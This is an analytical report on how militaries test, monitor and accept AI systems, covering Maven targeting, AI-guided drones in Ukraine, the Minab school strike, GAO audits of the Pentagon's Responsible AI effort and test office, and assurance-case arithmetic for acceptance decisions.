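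Officials mostly describe this progress in terms of speed. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which managed Maven's image models, said one targeting cell had cut its timeline in an exercise from hours to minutes (Breaking Defense, 2025). In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, an official calls processing speed "the best way to measure what kind of a year you're having" and reports an 80% improvement in delay. Officials can easily measure speed and discuss it without revealing secrets, but a faster model can be wrong just as often.

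The best evidence of benefit comes from the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises in 2023 and 2024. CSIS cites an assessment that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. This would free many people for other work, including checking targets. CSIS also argues that Maven can speed up decisions without making analysis less rigorous, but gives no error rates to support this.

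The agency began a pilot scheme for accrediting image-recognition models in August 2024, as DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) reported. The scheme's criteria cover accuracy, reliability and security, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. By applying the same test to successive versions, the scheme could produce the comparison that outsiders lack. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer figure than the 60%, which is now too old to describe the system in use.

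### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Pilots steer many attack drones in Ukraine by video over a radio link, which jamming can cut just before impact. With AI guidance, the pilot marks a target while the link still works, and software then tracks the target in the camera image and steers the drone the rest of the way. A person still selects the target, so the drone would be semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive.

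Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. That reduces the average number of drones a unit needs for each hit from between five and ten to fewer than one and a half. These figures are estimates from people close to the fighting, not the results of a controlled trial.

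The estimate depends on which drones it counts. Suppose a unit launches 100 guided drones, 40 of them crash or lose their link before the pilot can mark a target, and 45 of the other 60 hit. The guidance software has a success rate of 75%, but only 45% of the drones launched hit their targets. A manufacturer is likely to quote the first figure, while a commander deciding how many drones to buy needs the second. The estimate may also reflect better pilots, if the best units receive the new equipment first.

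The software would still be useful even if the reported improvement were considerably exaggerated. If the hit rate rose only from 15% to 40% of all launches, the number of drones needed per hit would fall from almost seven to two and a half. For a country short of pilots and under constant attack, that is a strong reason to field the software early. An armed force could measure the improvement more reliably by randomly assigning guided and unguided drones within the same units and counting every launch.

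Long-range drones use a different kind of guidance. York cites an unnamed source who told CNN that onboard computers with satellite and terrain data let Ukrainian drones strike within metres of the aim point despite jamming, but the source gave no hit rate. Ukrainian attacks had by then reportedly disrupted 12–14% of Russia's oil-refining capacity. That figure doesn't show how much AI contributed, because it also depends on the number of drones, the choice of refineries and gaps in Russian air defences.

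Feedback from the front replaces much of the formal qualification used elsewhere. Units try a new version, tell the maker what failed and receive a revised one, sometimes within days. They also earn points toward more equipment when they confirm strikes on video. The points reward good drones as well as good pilots, but they give units little reason to record misses.

This informal process works well for finding errors that are frequent and do little damage. When a guided drone misses a tank, the unit loses an inexpensive weapon and sees the problem again the next day. The process is much worse at finding rare errors with serious consequences, such as software that switches from a tank to an ambulance when smoke hides the tank. The video link has often dropped by then, so the pilot may never learn what the drone hit.

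Success at following a marked target is also weak evidence that software can find targets by itself. Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on American drones. The Maven team adapted its models to recognise Chinese destroyers, which they sometimes managed to do. But the models arrived late and were hard to fit to different kinds of drone, and some manufacturers preferred their own models.

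Manson also heard an argument for accepting weaker recognition at sea. If civilian ships have had time to leave a declared war zone, a model that detects a ship without identifying it might be good enough there, but not in a city. The argument rightly ties acceptance to an operating domain, but it holds only if civilians and friendly forces have left. Someone would have to check that before each use, because testing the model cannot establish it.

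### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern city of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission concluded that a US airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles. The mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

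US forces openly used AI, including Maven, in the campaign. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US Central Command, spoke of a "variety of advanced AI tools" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). None of this establishes what AI contributed to the strike on the school.

According to EconoTimes, anonymous people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and that Maven then included it among the recommended targets. They thought some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg also reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, and linked this to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that software ordered or carried out the attack.

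The United States has not officially accepted responsibility, although Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which also relays Bloomberg's reporting. Pentagon officials say that human commanders decide on strikes, and that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own and cannot correct errors in the military's authoritative intelligence databases.

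Both accounts could be true. Software can put a school on a list because of an old record, and a person can approve the list. How much the approver checked remains in dispute. One officer told Manson about agreeing with an algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not ensure control over AI-supported decisions. The first day's targets, about 1,000 in all, averaged one every 86 seconds, but many teams worked in parallel and could have prepared some targets long before the war, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on the school.

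If the allegations are right, a test of Maven's image recognition would probably have missed the problem, because a model can correctly find a building in a satellite picture while the database lists the wrong purpose for it. Faster targeting then leads to more strikes based on such errors. If 1% of the records behind the 13,000 targets struck in the first month had been out of date, about 130 strikes would have relied on false information. Testers could look for this weakness by planting outdated records in an exercise.

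Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes. Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more open-source information and strengthened its reviews of planned targets. These changes are meant to fix the reported cause, but the Pentagon has released no test results showing how many outdated records they catch. Maven also cannot correct the database, so a flag does little good until someone updates the record.

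The formal inquiry began in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Bloomberg's sources said in October that officials planned to withhold the findings until after the 3 November midterm elections. O'Connor reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released them. Until it does, claims about AI's role in the strike depend on anonymous testimony.

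### Whether AI has changed the risk to civilians

A single mistaken strike cannot show whether AI makes such errors more or less common, because they also happen without it. In 1988, for example, a US warship that used no AI shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. To measure AI's effect, investigators would need to know how many strikes were made with and without it, and how much harm each group caused.

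Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, attempted a comparison for Somalia with Airwars, an organisation that records civilian casualties. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures for the two years on either side of Maven's arrival in December 2017:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
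| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with so few strikes, chance alone would produce a difference of that size roughly one time in four. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which relaxed the standard for approving strikes there. The operators had also disconnected Maven for part of the later period. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The figures do not support the claim that Maven reduced civilian harm, but they are not good evidence that it increased harm either.

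A single case can be equally hard to classify. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the strike killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. A record of detections would count the event as a success because the vehicle was there, but it would not show whether the vehicle was a lawful target, which the model had no part in deciding.

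Maven's supporters make claims that are just as hard to check. In 2021, an American drone strike carried out without Maven's help killed ten civilians in Kabul. A member of the project's team argued that using AI to analyze the drone's video would have saved them. The Pentagon could test this by running its models on recordings of past mistakes, mixed with recordings of correct strikes.

Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides. Lewis added that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them. One simple feature would be a field in every strike record listing the AI tools that contributed and what they recommended. Without it, even officials with full access to secret files would struggle to make the comparison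 that Shabibi attempted.

### Monitoring and retesting after fielding

Monitoring can find some of these problems before an inquiry has to. The easiest part to automate is drift detection, which compares the data a system receives in use with the data testers used. Engineers might sort the counter-drone gun's images into four bands of brightness and calculate a population stability index:

PSI = Σ (uᵢ − tᵢ) × ln(uᵢ ÷ tᵢ)

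Here tᵢ is the share of test images in band i and uᵢ is the share of images from recent use in that band. If the test images are spread evenly over the four bands and the winter images are split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% from darkest to brightest, the index is 0.23. Banks use the same index to monitor credit scoring, and often treat 0.1 as a reason to look closer and 0.25 as a major shift.

Those limits are conventions and have no special meaning for a weapon. A large shift in brightness may not harm the model's performance, while a new decoy can defeat the model without moving the index. Engineers therefore also need to measure how often the model is right, which requires people to label a sample of recent images.

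The sample has to be fairly large. Suppose the gun's model was wrong on 5% of images in testing. If analysts check 100 images a month and raise an alarm at ten or more errors, they will get a false alarm in about 3% of months. But if the error rate doubles to 10%, they will notice in only 55% of months. If they check 400 images and raise an alarm at 29 or more errors, false alarms will be about as rare, and they will detect the doubling in 97% of months. The sample must also include images in which the model found nothing. Otherwise a mine-hunting vehicle could miss more and more mines without its operators noticing, because they see only the objects it flags.

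Incident reports cover events too rare for sampling to catch. The Defense Science Board often lacked the data to establish exactly what had gone wrong with Patriot. A useful log for a learned system would record the sensor data, the model version, the model's label and confidence, and what the operator saw and did. It should include near misses, such as a crew refusing to fire at an aircraft that the software had labelled as hostile. Software should also record uneventful engagements automatically, because ten incident reports from a base indicate a much higher incident rate after 100 engagements than after 10,000.

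None of this works if users do not know that a component contains AI. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends contract terms requiring suppliers to disclose which parts of a system use AI techniques that raise new problems for testing or maintenance.

Before fielding a system, armed forces should decide what will trigger retesting, while nobody is under pressure to keep the system running. For the gun, triggers could include a drift score or error rate above a set limit, a new type of drone, a move to another base, the loss of a data link and any engagement of a friendly aircraft. The response can vary with the danger. A change of season might require only rerunning recorded tests, but a lost data link should probably switch off automatic fire at once. Under such a rule, the Patriot battery in Kuwait would have had to change how it operated as soon as it deployed without its communications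 equipment.

When an update has caused the problem, the quickest remedy is to return to an earlier version. The armed force has to keep the old model with its software and settings, and practise the change, since an old model may not work with a new camera. Going back does not help when the surroundings have changed. In February 2022, for example, an older version of Maven would have been no better at finding tanks in snow. When this happens, commanders have to restrict the system or stop using it until engineers have retrained the model and testers have retested it.

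## What audits and surveys find about practice

For its report of 14 October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's tenets of "Responsible AI", according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

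The six tenets come from a memo that the deputy secretary of defense signed in May 2021. They include oversight across the department, verification and real-time monitoring. In 2022 the department turned them into 64 tasks and, according to GAO, left the armed services and agencies to carry out most of them. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that the tenets are "a memo" and not a department instruction, although the department had signalled that people should follow them. The Pentagon's 2024 manual on testing AI has more authority and also calls for a monitoring plan.

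### What ten answers can establish

Ten organisations each answered the survey about one project. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the organisations as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks by itself. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, so the answers were more than a year old when GAO published them.

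GAO warns that its sample of ten projects cannot show how common these problems are. The department had counted 378 projects by February 2026, and officials thought the real total was probably higher. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, three "don't know" answers would be compatible with a rate of anywhere from 7% to 65% across all projects, at 95% confidence.

Some of the projects were also at an early stage. An official whose model has not yet been through a trial may not know who will monitor it in three years, which makes the answer less alarming. But monitoring is easiest to arrange early, while engineers can still add recording equipment to the design and lawyers can still add data terms to the contract.

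The four officials who said they had identified no risks may give as much cause for concern as the six who reported some. Every system has some risk in operations, and the American safety standard starts by requiring engineers to list the hazards, which a team can then work through. Identifying none could mean that the tool is harmless, that the project was too young for the question, or that nobody had looked. The published answers do not show which explanation applies.

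The finding on requirements probably matters more, because contractors build to meet the requirements and testers measure against them. If the requirements for the mine-hunting vehicle don't include monitoring, the maker may save storage by recording only the objects the vehicle flags, leaving no record of the mines it missed.

The favourable answers also need caution, since officials were describing their own projects. Nine organisations had set up oversight bodies "in guidance" or taken steps towards it, and seven had done the same for oversight activities. A service can meet this low standard with a document that creates a board, even if the board has never sent a project back.

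Two of the written responses describe fixable obstacles. The Marine Corps said that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. The Air Force said that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, which makes it hard for testers to confirm that their held-out data are new to the model. The test manual and CNAS both recommend contract terms on access and disclosure to prevent this, so the Air Force's answer suggests that at least some contracts lack such terms or that suppliers resist them.

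### Three people for the whole department

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office runs the policy through a small Responsible AI division. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for the division, including an AI ethicist. As of February 2026, three were filled. Officials told GAO that the office was unlikely to fill the others or add staff while it was being restructured. The office had moved down a level in August 2025, from reporting to the deputy secretary to reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering.

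The working council that is supposed to coordinate the policy did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that they had problems during the gap that collaboration would have helped with. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating work from the 2022 plan, and the Air Force, which was building its own oversight structure, had trouble finding out what others had done. The council still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it meets, and GAO thinks it could stop meeting again. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks from 2022 were unfinished.

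These findings do not show that any particular system is unsafe. A service with its own good testers may not need much from a central office, and counting tasks gives a training course the same weight as a test method. The staffing gap will most hurt small organisations that buy one or two AI tools and have nobody who has tested a learned model.

GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both by email. NPR confirmed that it had done neither by 22 October, though eight days is too short a time to judge it by. Its response to an older recommendation is more telling. GAO had earlier asked the Pentagon for a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed, planned in August 2024 to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, and said it needed more money. By September 2025 it had sent GAO nothing further.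 Until it finishes identifying this workforce, it can't say how many AI testers it has or how many more it needs.

The January 2026 AI strategy changed the meaning of "Responsible AI" to using models free from suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The 2021 tenets, by contrast, concern how people build, check and monitor models. A project could meet the new definition without doing any monitoring, so the next auditors may have to decide which version to audit against.

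### The test office after the 2025 cuts

DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, has been much smaller since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilian and 15 military posts on 27 May 2025. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) gives his reasons: an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require, and these slowed the delivery of weapons. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year. That is about 0.02% of the $1.5 trillion the Pentagon later requested for 2027, so speed is a much stronger argument for the cuts than savings.

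GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, reports that the office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the order. Of these, 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO found that civilian numbers recovered from 30 to 45 by January 2026, but unevenly. Posts for assessing cyber security fell from ten to five and then rose to nine, while those for land warfare fell from 19 to four and had risen only to five. One of the two directorates that closed had handled emerging technologies, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

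The oversight list shrank as well, though by less:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 (May 2025) | 45 (January 2026) |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) |
| Programmes per post | 2.1 | 3.8 |

The posts include administrative staff, so the "action officers" who assess individual programmes have a heavier load than the last row shows. They told GAO they had been given more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields such as electronic warfare, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the order stopped a contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, the non-profit centre that stores the data. Cuts to secure offices made classified programmes harder to follow.

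The office also replaced its deputy directors, who were senior executives roughly equal to two-star generals, with action officers doing two jobs. This loss of rank may matter as much as the loss of headcount, because an evaluator who wants to delay a popular weapon has to argue with generals.

Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, some because they had been cancelled or merged, and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. The Aerosol Vapor Chemical Agent Detector, which warns troops of chemical weapons, was in the last group. Its supplier had changed the detection software to reduce false alarms and installed a heat sink to stop the device overheating. DOT&E ended its independent oversight in July 2025, saying that development had stabilised, although retesting was not complete and the office could not yet evaluate the device accurately.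 Retesting was to continue under plans the office had approved, and a decision on full-rate production was due in March 2026. DOT&E does not describe the software as AI, but changing a detection algorithm can make earlier test results obsolete.

### Fast-track programmes

DOT&E's oversight is thinnest for the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route for prototypes and nearly field-ready equipment. In February 2026 its oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, or about 14%, even though Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to monitor more of them. The figures appear in a letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, which quotes GAO's findings (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

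Action officers feared that the services could use the fast route to avoid operational and live-fire tests, but GAO does not report a case in which a service did so for that reason. The 14% share is not too low in itself, because many of the 110 programmes may be radios or trucks that need no special attention from Washington. The services' own test agencies can still test those that DOT&E leaves alone. The percentage does not show whether the 15 programmes DOT&E oversees are the most dangerous ones, which matters more. The law does not name middle-tier programmes among those DOT&E must oversee, so the office has to use its own judgement to choose them, with fewer staff than before. GAO suggested that Congress consider making the duty explicit.

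The effect of the cuts on test quality isn't visible yet. DOT&E rated about the same share of testing adequate in fiscal 2025 as over the previous nine years, but the fiscal year ended only four months after Hegseth's order, and services plan operational tests long before they run them. The office also commonly attached conditions to the test plans it approved that year, for instance because the programme had too few test events or had not covered arctic and tropical environments. Those conditions help only if someone later checks that the programme met them.

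Future figures will be hard to interpret for another reason. If DOT&E reports fewer faulty weapons in 2027, the weapons may have improved, or fewer people may have been looking for faults. GAO warns of "undocumented" shortfalls, which do not appear in DOT&E's statistics.

### Testing that starts too late

Auditors have asked for better test policy as well as more testing. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) argued that better policy would deliver weapons sooner. It compared Pentagon policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds, asking users for feedback throughout, and using digital twins and threads. A digital twin is a computer model of a product that engineers update with data from the real one, and a digital thread links the data from design, production and testing.

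The policies for software and urgent needs contained some of this, but those for major programmes and the middle tier, which receive most of the funding, mostly did not. GAO found the same gap in the strategies and test plans of the programmes it examined.

Companies are an imperfect guide for armed forces because companies' customers are not trying to defeat the product. A carmaker can recall a car with a weak spot, but a gun crew may discover one in its weapon when an attacker exploits it. Still, the four practices suit learned models. A model that engineers retrain every month needs repeated testing anyway, and a tester who joins after the contract is signed has missed the best chance to obtain the training data.

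GAO made 13 recommendations, all still open in March 2026:

| Who has to act | Number | Response | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | 4 | Accepted | Three by the end of 2026, one by January 2028 |
| Air Force | 3 | Partly accepted | End of 2026 |
| Army | 3 | Accepted | End of 2027 |
| Navy | 3 | Two partly accepted, one rejected | End of 2027 for two; no date for the third |

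The Navy rejected a rule requiring testers' plans to include agreements with users on how users will give feedback throughout the process. It will instead recommend that programme managers invite fleet representatives to their test working groups. A manager who is behind schedule can ignore a recommendation, so sailors might first use the mine-hunting vehicle in its final operational test, when redesigning a confusing display is expensive.

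The January 2026 strategy calls for leading commercial models to be in use within 30 days of release, but some of the policies on how to involve testers will not be ready until 2027 or 2028. Several generations of models will probably pass through the system before then. The two audits are also in tension, because bringing testers in early takes more of their time on each programme, and the central test office has had much less tester time available since May 2025.

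GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* examined 13 purchases of AI at four agencies, including the Department of Defense. The agencies were buying AI in many different ways as the technology changed, and GAO thought they could avoid repeating mistakes by sharing lessons. The agencies accepted all of GAO's recommendations. Some of the purchases were civilian, so the study is better evidence about how governments buy AI than about how armed forces test weapons. It is consistent with the October report, in which parts of the department struggled to share lessons while their council was not meeting.

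### Where the Pentagon and its critics disagree

The Pentagon formally accepts most audit recommendations, but its later actions can contradict them. It agreed to both recommendations in October 2026 and rejected only one of the 13 from December 2025. Yet the same GAO report states that the department agreed to address its staff shortage and that its AI office expects to leave the vacant posts unfilled. The number of accepted recommendations is therefore a poor measure of progress. A better one is the date when a new policy took effect or a new employee started work.

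The cuts to DOT&E are a more open dispute. Hegseth's order cited an internal study that recommended the smaller staff. Warren and Norcross wrote in August 2026 that the department had produced no analysis to justify the cuts, and asked for the study. They also asked about the role of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, which the Pentagon had acknowledged was involved in the review. Congress had separately told the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation affected testing, and by May 2026 the office had missed that deadline. Both sides could be partly right. An office of 126 posts may well have contained duplicated work, and GAO found that some processes had become simpler. But the officials who do the assessments say they can't cover the remaining work, and the department has published nothing that contradicts them.

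Outsiders also have less information than before. On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports. The Pentagon called this a "proactive measure" for operational security, according to POGO (2026), a watchdog group that has since posted copies. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) gives an official's fuller explanation that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports.

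That worry has some basis, because software can now combine thousands of pages of scattered findings in minutes. It is a weak reason to withdraw old reports, which any serious adversary will have saved years ago, but a better reason to restrict future ones. The law requires an unclassified version for Congress, and POGO argues that another statute requires the Pentagon to publish it. If future reports stay behind a login, people outside government will not be able to check whether the smaller office finds less.

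### From files to performance

All of this evidence is about what departments do, not how well their systems work. An auditor can establish facts that a department can hardly dispute, such as that a post is empty, a council did not meet or a test plan lacks a section on monitoring. Suppose two services buy counter-drone guns. One has a complete file, a well-staffed review board and a recognition model that fails in fog. The other has a thin file and a model that happens to work. An audit would correctly rate the first service's procedures higher, even though its gun is worse. Over many purchases, the careful service should do better because it is more likely to discover problems like the fog failure before an attack. The October survey is far too small to test this.

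An audit of British policy would need to do more than count signatures, because a team that overrates its own controls under JSP 936 still gets a valid signature, but from someone too junior. An auditor could ask independent assessors to rate a sample of projects again without seeing the first rating, and record how often someone more senior should have given the approval.

A larger American survey could also connect procedures with results. GAO would need a random sample of about 77 of the 378 known projects to estimate, within ten percentage points, what share lack a monitoring plan. That would mean many interviews, but auditors could read the plans instead of asking officials whether they exist. For a few of the riskiest systems, they could have an independent laboratory rerun the model on data the supplier has never seen and compare the result with the score in the system's file.

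## How evidence becomes a decision to accept

A score on recorded images, a count of live trials and simulation results have no common scale. An assurance case connects them by breaking one claim about the system into smaller claims and linking each to the evidence for it.

### Building an assurance case

In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, who work for the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, propose the same top-level claim for every military AI system. The claim is that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which concerns a computer model of British airspace, lists the parts that accompany such a claim, including the context of use, a strategy for grouping claims and evidence,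 the assumptions, and the reasons for the team's choices.

Suppose a coastal base wants the counter-drone gun, with an operator confirming every shot. About 1,000 friendly aircraft pass within range each year. The top-level claim is that the gun will protect the base without unacceptable danger to those aircraft.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The gun stops at least 80% of drones | It stopped 90 of 100 in live trials | The attackers followed a script |
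| The model mislabels fewer than 0.1% of friendly aircraft | It made no such error on 3,000 recorded passes | Few recordings show helicopters flying low |
| Crews confirm fewer than 20% of wrong labels | Testers planted errors in a simulator | The crews knew that errors were likely |
| The barrel cannot point into the main air corridor | Engineers inspected and tested a mechanical stop | A mechanic could refit the stop wrongly |
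| The other claims stay true after delivery | The base has a plan for monitoring and retesting | It may lack people to label new images |

The argument explains why the smaller claims together support the main one, and here it is partly arithmetic. If the model mislabels at most 0.1% of 1,000 aircraft a year and crews confirm at most 20% of those labels, the gun fires wrongly at most 0.2 times a year. The two limits come from different tests, each with 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. If 900 of the 1,000 aircraft use the corridor that the mechanical stop protects, the limit falls to 0.02 a year, or one wrongful shot in 50 years. To show the same reduction by testing the model alone, it would have to label about 30,000 recordings without an error.

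The multiplication may also give the wrong result. Haze that causes the model to mislabel an aircraft may hide it from the crew too, and they would then confirm more than 20% of the wrong labels. The 100 aircraft outside the corridor may include most of the low-flying helicopters, which are missing from the recordings.

Engineers call such doubts defeaters, and *Defeater Cards* (2026) covers how to describe and manage them. A doubt can concern the claim itself (someone saw the gun track a helicopter), the evidence (half the recordings are near-copies) or the step from the evidence to the claim (the recordings come from a desert). The team can resolve a doubt with more work, restrict the system so that the doubt no longer matters, or leave it for the risk owner to accept.

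Combining the evidence in one argument also exposes gaps between specialists. Kapusta and colleagues describe a security team that looks for familiar software flaws but doesn't test altered images, and a safety board that checks a robot's mechanics without considering such images. Both find the system acceptable, but nobody has tested whether an altered image could make the robot move dangerously.

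Assurance cases have serious weaknesses. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports on discussions with people who would have to use them. Auditors lack objective criteria, so two of them may judge the same case differently. Suppliers want to keep parts of their argument secret, and very few people know both safety engineering and data science. A team can also write a case to justify a decision it has already made. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review found that the people who prepared the case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Having an independent reviewer look for reasons to doubt the case gives some protection against this.

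### Writing acceptance criteria

A test criterion needs a threshold, an operating domain and a required confidence. Without them, nobody can say when the gun has failed a requirement to "reliably defeat small drones". For example, the gun must stop at least 80% of drones under 25 kilograms, by day or night, when visibility exceeds two kilometres, and testers must show this with 95% confidence. In 100 trials, the gun passes if no more than 13 drones get through. A gun that really stops 85% would fail that test about two times in three, so the maker needs to design for a rate well above 80%.

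The criterion should also cover conditions outside the domain. For example, in thick fog, the gun might have to warn its crew and hold fire. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) requires teams to demonstrate that a system behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside its domain.

JSP 936 also requires teams to demonstrate performance "to a level of confidence that is commensurate with the risk associated with failure". It gives no figures, so each team has to choose them. Raising confidence from 90% to 99% doubles the number of failure-free trials needed, while cutting the permitted failure rate to a tenth multiplies it by ten. A team could therefore follow the wording by raising only the confidence level, and show with great confidence that a dangerous gun fails less than 1% of the time, when that rate may still be too high.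 The permitted failure rate must also fall as the possible harm rises.

### When the average improves but a new error appears

Another way to set a threshold is to compare a system with whatever it replaces. JSP 936 allows teams to argue that the new system is "globally at least equivalent" to the old one if the existing performance targets are still acceptable. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military aviation, repeats the principle for aircraft in *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025). Neither document defines "globally", but the natural reading is that a system may be worse in some respects if it is at least as good overall.

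Suppose a navy compares the mine-hunting vehicle with its crewed ships on 1,000 practice mines, of which 100 have a coating that weakens their sonar echo:

| | Missed by crewed ships | Missed by the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 900 ordinary mines | 90 | 9 |
| 100 coated mines | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 59 |

The vehicle misses 41% fewer mines than the crews, 59 rather than 100, so it passes if judged on its average performance. But the crews' mistakes are scattered, so a second crewed search would find nine-tenths of the mines that the first one missed, leaving ten. The vehicle may miss the same mines every time, in which case a second pass would still leave 59. The vehicle also misses half of all coated mines, while the crews miss a tenth, and an enemy who discovers this weakness will lay only coated mines.

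JSP 936 supports both a loose and a strict reading. In one paragraph it accepts some wrong outputs if the overall outcome is acceptable, and warns that refusing to accept any could waste the gains from AI. In the next it suggests arguing that the "specific risk" from the AI is no greater than that of the system it replaces. A buyer could apply the strict reading to errors that an enemy can exploit or that endanger other people, and the loose reading to the rest. Both readings require measuring the error rate of the present method, so the crews must go through the same trial as the vehicle.

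### The break-even rule

Equivalence does not account for how much a system would help. Under the break-even rule, which does, a force accepts a system if its expected benefit per use exceeds the probability of failure multiplied by the loss from a failure. If each use brings a benefit of 100 and a failure causes a loss of 10,000, the system is worth having when it fails in fewer than 1% of uses (100 ÷ 10,000). Both figures must be in the same unit and measured against the present method, because drones also kill people at a base that has no gun.

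The rule for accepting a system can use the expected failure rate, which is less demanding than a confidence requirement. An official who initially treats all failure rates as equally likely and then sees n trials without a failure should expect a rate of 1 ÷ (n + 2), which drops below 1% after 99 trials. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure. The extra 200 trials make it less likely that a system with a higher failure rate passes by luck, which matters most when a mistake would be hard to undo.

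An armed force can use the same arithmetic to decide when more testing is worthwhile. Suppose a system is either good, failing in 0.2% of uses, or bad, failing in 4%. With the benefit and loss above, a good system gains 80 per use on average and a bad one loses 300. The force expects to use the system 1,000 times before replacing it. It could run 100 trials first and accept the system if it fails no more than once, but it would lose 100 of those uses to the delay.

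| | Officials are 80% sure it is good | Officials are 99% sure it is good |
|---|---|---|
| Accept now | Gain of 4,000 | Gain of 76,200 |
| Test first | Gain of 51,900 | Gain of 69,800 |

At 80%, testing is worth up to about 480 per trial. At 99%, testing would be a mistake even if trials were free, because the result would seldom change the decision and the delay would do more harm than the occasional bad system. Testing is therefore worthwhile when officials are unsure, a bad system would do great damage, and the delay is short compared with the time in service.

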